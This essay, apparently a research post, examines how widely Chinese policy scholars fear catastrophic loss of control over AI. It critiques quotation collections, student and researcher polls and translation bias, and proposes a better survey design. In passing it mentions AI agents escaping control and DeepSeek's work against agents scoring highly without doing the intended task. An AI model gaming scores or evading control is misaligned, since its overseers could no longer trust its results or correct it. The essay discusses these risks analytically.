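Company plans support his view. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", although the company's chief executive signed the 2024 Beijing statement against AI that improves itself autonomously. The blogger got the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Graylin likewise found that laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work". People who expect AI to be no more than a very good worker have less reason to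 fear losing control of it.

Some later news counts against Graylin's view. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control along with biological risks. In October, Concordia wrote about a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's efforts to stop agents from earning high scores without doing the intended task. These steps are modest, but they concern how models behave as well as what they say about politics.

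Writers outside China continued to doubt that the motives were the same. The Straits Times opinion column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (September 2026) argues that Beijing has a more immediate fear of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, describes China's AI race as inseparable from the Party's need to stay in control.

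Sheehan and Singer write that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, so a wish to preserve the Party's power is also a reason to fear runaway AI. China and the West could therefore agree that they need a reliable way to shut a model down but disagree about when to use it, since the same switch could stop a runaway agent or shut off a chatbot for its answers about Taiwan.

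## How common each view is among Chinese policy scholars

Each of the four main views has named supporters among Chinese policy scholars, but nobody seems to know how many scholars hold each one. No representative survey of these scholars on catastrophic AI risk appears to exist in English, though there may be one in Chinese. Any estimate has to rely on collections of quotations or on polls of other people.

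News reports tend to generalize about the whole country, and neither of these two examples is about scholars. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) carries a caption saying that for "many in China" doomsday warnings "feel remote and distinctly Western". "Many" could mean anything from a twentieth of the population, about 70 million people, to nearly all of it. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026) puts the share who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks at 69%, but attributes the figure only to "a recent survey".

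### Collections of quotations

The best-known estimate comes from Wasil and Durgin, who concluded in July 2024 that "some influential minority of Chinese scholars" had expressed concern about existential risk. They began with the Chinese term for AGI and used it to find other keywords, such as those for existential risk and alignment. They favored statements by officials, senior professors and people likely to advise the government. They did the same for the United States.

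Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security. Such a search can show that worried scholars exist but not what share they make up, because it leaves out everyone who isn't worried. They describe their method as subjective and don't say how many scholars they found or considered, so "minority" is their impression. Of their seven sample quotations about safety in China, four come from computer scientists, three from a government standards document, and none from a policy scholar.

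Two months earlier, Concordia AI (2024) had used a very similar phrase in *The State of AI Safety in China*, writing that a "small but influential group" of Chinese experts had agreed with foreign scholars on red lines for AI. According to its chapter on expert views, Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who founded 01.AI, was one of three experts who wanted AI companies to devote a minimum share of staff or money to safety, ranging from 10% to 20%. The chapter also cites Zhang Weiwen, who directs a biosafety center at Tianjin University, on the risks of combining AI with synthetic biology. It is a useful guide to which ideas had reached influential advisers by 2024, but it doesn't include how many other experts had considered these ideas and rejected them.

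The two conclusions support each other less than they seem to, because both rely partly on the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where the same few people signed successive statements.

Concordia reports that Gao Wen of Peking University wrote two articles for Party newspapers in late 2023 in which he noted that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". At the Shanghai conference the following July, he described AGI as a distant possibility. He would seem alarmed or calm depending on which source was quoted, so even an accurate quotation can misrepresent a person's view.

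Concordia released a new edition of its report in July 2026. More recent quotations would help identify which arguments are current, but a longer list of names still wouldn't show what percentage of scholars hold each view.

### The poll of Tsinghua and Peking University students

Corvino and Li (2024), in *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, provide the most detailed figures. In April 2024 they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. Graduates of both universities often become influential. They recruited students through each university's "Treehole", an online platform open only to its current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each.

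| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| AI will develop safely without US-China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% | 13.6% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| AI could pose an extinction-level threat | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |
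| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |

Students also ranked the likeliest causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

That ranking doesn't measure how likely the students thought AI was to cause human extinction. A student who saw a 5% chance of it would still put AI last if the other causes seemed likelier. American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question, so the result isn't distinctively Chinese. When the students ranked the risks of AI alone, existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices, behind surveillance or loss of privacy, which received 26.6%.

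The 17.3% figure is also ambiguous. Students were asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race", but Corvino and Li report the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could. A student who thought the danger was real but too distant to worry about could reasonably have answered either way.

The poll is weak evidence about policy scholars because students of every subject could take part, and they answered before DeepSeek's success, Anthropic's Mythos model and the escape of OpenAI's agents. Corvino and Li didn't ask whether warnings about AI serve American interests, so the poll can't show how common that suspicion was, even among students.

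### Why the usual margin of error doesn't apply

With 1,028 answers, the poll might seem precise. If *n* people are a simple random sample and a share *p* of them give a certain answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is largest when opinion is evenly split. For 1,028 people, that maximum is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,028), or about 3.1 percentage points. The margin is 2.3 points for the 17.3% who thought AI could threaten humanity with extinction, which gives a range from 15.0% to 19.6%.

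But this formula only accounts for chance error in a random sample, and these students chose to take part. Suppose that 30% of all students at the two universities feared extinction from AI, but that they were half as likely as the others to answer. They would make up 15 of every 85 respondents, or 17.6%. Now suppose that only 10% feared extinction but were twice as likely to answer, perhaps because the subject interested them. They would make up 20 of every 110 respondents, or 18.2%. Both results are close to Corvino and Li's, although the true share is three times as high in the first case. Surveying 100,000 students in the same way would cut the calculated margin to about 0.3 points but would not correct either error.

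Corvino and Li compared the ratio of men to women in their sample with the likely ratio at the two universities, which they had to estimate from indirect sources. The match is mildly reassuring, but the sample could still have had the wrong mix of engineers and lawyers, or of worried and unworried students.

Signatures on international statements are even harder to turn into a percentage. The main texts have four identifiable signatories who are policy scholars at mainland universities. That would be 80% of those invited if the organizers had asked five such scholars, but 2% if they had asked 200. For an open letter, even knowing the number of invitations wouldn't be enough, because some people sign without one and others never hear of the letter. If China had 1,000 policy scholars, four signatures would show only that at least 0.4% of them were willing to support such a text.

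### Polls of AI researchers

Pollsters have asked computer scientists about AI risk more often than they have asked policy scholars. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%.

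About 8% of respondents who gave a country, roughly 300 people, worked in China. The survey was only in English, and its table of worries combines all countries. If researchers in China had answered like everyone else, about ten would have named existential risk, too few to support any conclusion about Chinese opinion. The response rate was 7.6%, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been overrepresented.

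The wording of the question can greatly change the result. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an AI Impacts survey asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and half put the probability at 5% or more. That doesn't contradict the 3.4%, because a researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. Either figure, quoted alone, could mislead readers about how worried experts are.

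*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could support that because of job losses or the concentration of power, without expecting AI to escape human control.

According to Corvino and Li, a poll in China by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI found that 76% of young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields thought "strong AI" was achievable, though most didn't expect it before 2050. In a separate poll by the center, with an entirely Chinese sample, 27.4% supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Only 5.65% supported pausing all research on large models, while 90.81% wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services.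 The low support for a pause is somewhat more credible because Zeng had signed the call for one and had no obvious reason to want that result, although the sample may still have been unrepresentative.

These polls are consistent with many educated people in China wanting AI to be regulated but not stopped. That position is closest to the view that loss of control is possible but other dangers come first. Saying that most policy scholars agree would be a guess, since they know more about regulation than the average student and depend more on the state than many engineers do.

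### How translation and compilation distort the picture

Foreign readers mostly see what someone chose to translate. Logogram selected three scientists who were among the most vocal on safety and had received less attention abroad than some others. This is a sensible way to introduce lesser-known thinkers, but it can't show what quieter scientists believe. Wasil and Durgin used existing English translations where they could, so their paper partly reflects earlier translators' choices.

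Even modest selection by translators can make warnings of catastrophe seem more common than they are. Suppose Chinese scholars publish 100 articles about AI's dangers, and ten of them warn of catastrophe. If translators pick five of those ten and six of the other 90, almost half of the translated articles will warn of catastrophe.

Quoting the same expert repeatedly can also make alarm seem more common than it is. Wasil and Durgin quote Zeng's warnings from 2023, and so does MIRI. A reader who finds Zeng in four collections may think that four different experts are alarmed.

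Those who compile Chinese views on AI risk also have aims that can affect what they include. Kwan Yee Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, describes Concordia as a "social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance", and its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction. It is therefore likely to notice warnings. Concordia highlighted Zheng Nanning's comments on self-improving AI even though they filled only one slide of a talk. But it also publicized CAICT's decision to rank loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, which MIRI would have had less reason to include in a paper arguing that China would cooperate. The Global Times selected in the opposite direction when it collected criticism of Amodei's essay.

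Scholars also choose their own subjects, and those who think AI might destroy humanity are probably more likely to write about it than those who find the idea far-fetched.

### Counting journal articles

A count of Chinese journal articles could include scholars who haven't been translated or polled. Concordia has counted technical papers, and found an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. The increase shows growing research activity, but Concordia's count includes work on watermarks and detecting faked video, which people can do without fearing a catastrophe.

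Counting keywords in policy journals would be even less reliable. *Shikong* does not always refer to AI escaping control, and related terms can also be misleading. According to the Carnegie Endowment, when Chinese officials called for "controllable" AI in earlier documents, they seem to have meant national security and sovereign control more than the technical safety of AI systems.

Counting articles that contain *shikong* ("loss of control") can overstate concern about runaway AI. Suppose 300 of 2,000 articles on AI policy, or 15%, contained the word. A researcher who read the 300 might find that 200 were about leaked data or online rumors, 70 mentioned runaway AI only at the end of a list, and 30 argued that it was a serious danger. Those 30 would be 1.5% of the articles, but the share of scholars could be different because one professor might have written ten of them.

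### Limits on public speech

Logogram argues that politically astute experts in China usually avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and that some prominent people repeat messages they have been told to promote. But where the leadership has not settled on a position, experts have considerable freedom, and their statements are some evidence of what they think.

Political pressure can also encourage scholars to voice concern. Xi explicitly mentioned loss of control in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project, describes this as his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. DigiChina adds that it is unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment as safety researchers use the word. A scholar who wanted to please officials could now warn about loss of control without knowing exactly what Xi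 meant.

Lee notes that by September the Foreign Ministry was complaining of "fearmongering". A scholar eager to please officials therefore had reason to sound calm, and could have written an anxious essay in August and a dismissive one in September without changing their mind.

Logogram also suggests that some experts may comment on AI safety to join what it calls a global class of "farsighted technical visionaries", especially if their interest is recent and they have little of substance to say. But it argues that the warnings are probably not mainly propaganda for foreigners, because most of those it examined were in Chinese and had Chinese audiences.

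Political caution can also affect polls. Corvino and Li promised students anonymity but needed their WeChat IDs to pay them, and acknowledge that students may have given socially acceptable answers. Large majorities agreed with the government on regulation and on cooperation with the United States. But at least some students seem to have answered frankly, since their most common first choice among AI's risks was surveillance or loss of privacy, a sensitive subject in a country with so many government cameras.

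### A study that could measure the four views

A better study would begin with a list of the people it was meant to describe. O'Donovan and colleagues had no list of AI researchers, so they built one from the author names on 43,325 articles. A study of Chinese policy scholars could start with people who have written Chinese articles on AI governance, but that would miss scholars who ignore AI because it doesn't impress them. It would therefore also need staff lists from schools of law, public policy and international relations, and from academies and think tanks.

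The organizers could then draw random samples from both groups, the scholars who had written about AI and those who hadn't. Suppose there were 500 scholars in the first group and 4,500 in the second, and the organizers surveyed 250 from each. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second feared a catastrophic loss of control, a simple average would be 25%. The correct figure for all 5,000 scholars would be 13%, because the second group is nine times as large. The organizers should publish the figure for each group as well as the combined one, since a government is more likely to consult the specialists.

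Raising the response rate would matter more than inviting more people. If 200 of the 500 invited scholars replied and 40 of them were worried, the true share among those invited could be anywhere from 8% to 68%, depending on how many of the other 300 were worried. If 450 replied and 90 were worried, the range would shrink to between 18% and 28%. A neutral invitation would help raise the response rate. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential threat.

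The organizers shouldn't collect WeChat IDs or names with the answers. They should also avoid asking for age, university and specialty together, because a small department may have only one maritime lawyer over 60.

Researchers could use a list experiment for the most sensitive questions. Half the scholars would see four harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The others would see the same four plus "The government is doing too little to prevent a loss of control over AI." If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% would agree with the added statement, but nobody could tell which scholars they were. This method is less precise than asking directly. With 225 people in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be around 18 percentage points.

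The survey should start with an open question about what worries scholars most, before any mention of extinction. Each of the four views would need its own question because the views overlap.

| View | Possible question |
|---|---|
| AI could escape human control and threaten survival | How likely is it that by 2050 people will permanently lose control of an AI system and more than a million will die as a result? |
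| Other dangers come first | How would you divide 100 million yuan between preventing loss of control, cyberattacks, fraud and unemployment? |
| Warnings serve American interests | Do American companies exaggerate the danger? Do their warnings help Washington restrict China, whether or not they are true? |
| Catastrophe is a common danger | Should China accept international inspections of its AI laboratories if the United States accepts the same ones? |

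In a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control, but Concordia notes that it isn't clear what "loss of control" meant. More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, is a better model. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They put it above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. The dates and numbers make the answers easier to compare, but a cyberattack that killed nobody could meet the financial threshold. A survey about human survival should therefore have a separate question about deaths. Its organizers could use *miejue* (extinction) in the question for half the scholars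 and the softer *shengcun fengxian* (survival risk) for the other half, to test how much the wording affects the answers.

Surveying the same scholars anonymously each year and comparing their answers with what they publish would show whether they had become more worried or only more willing to say so publicly.
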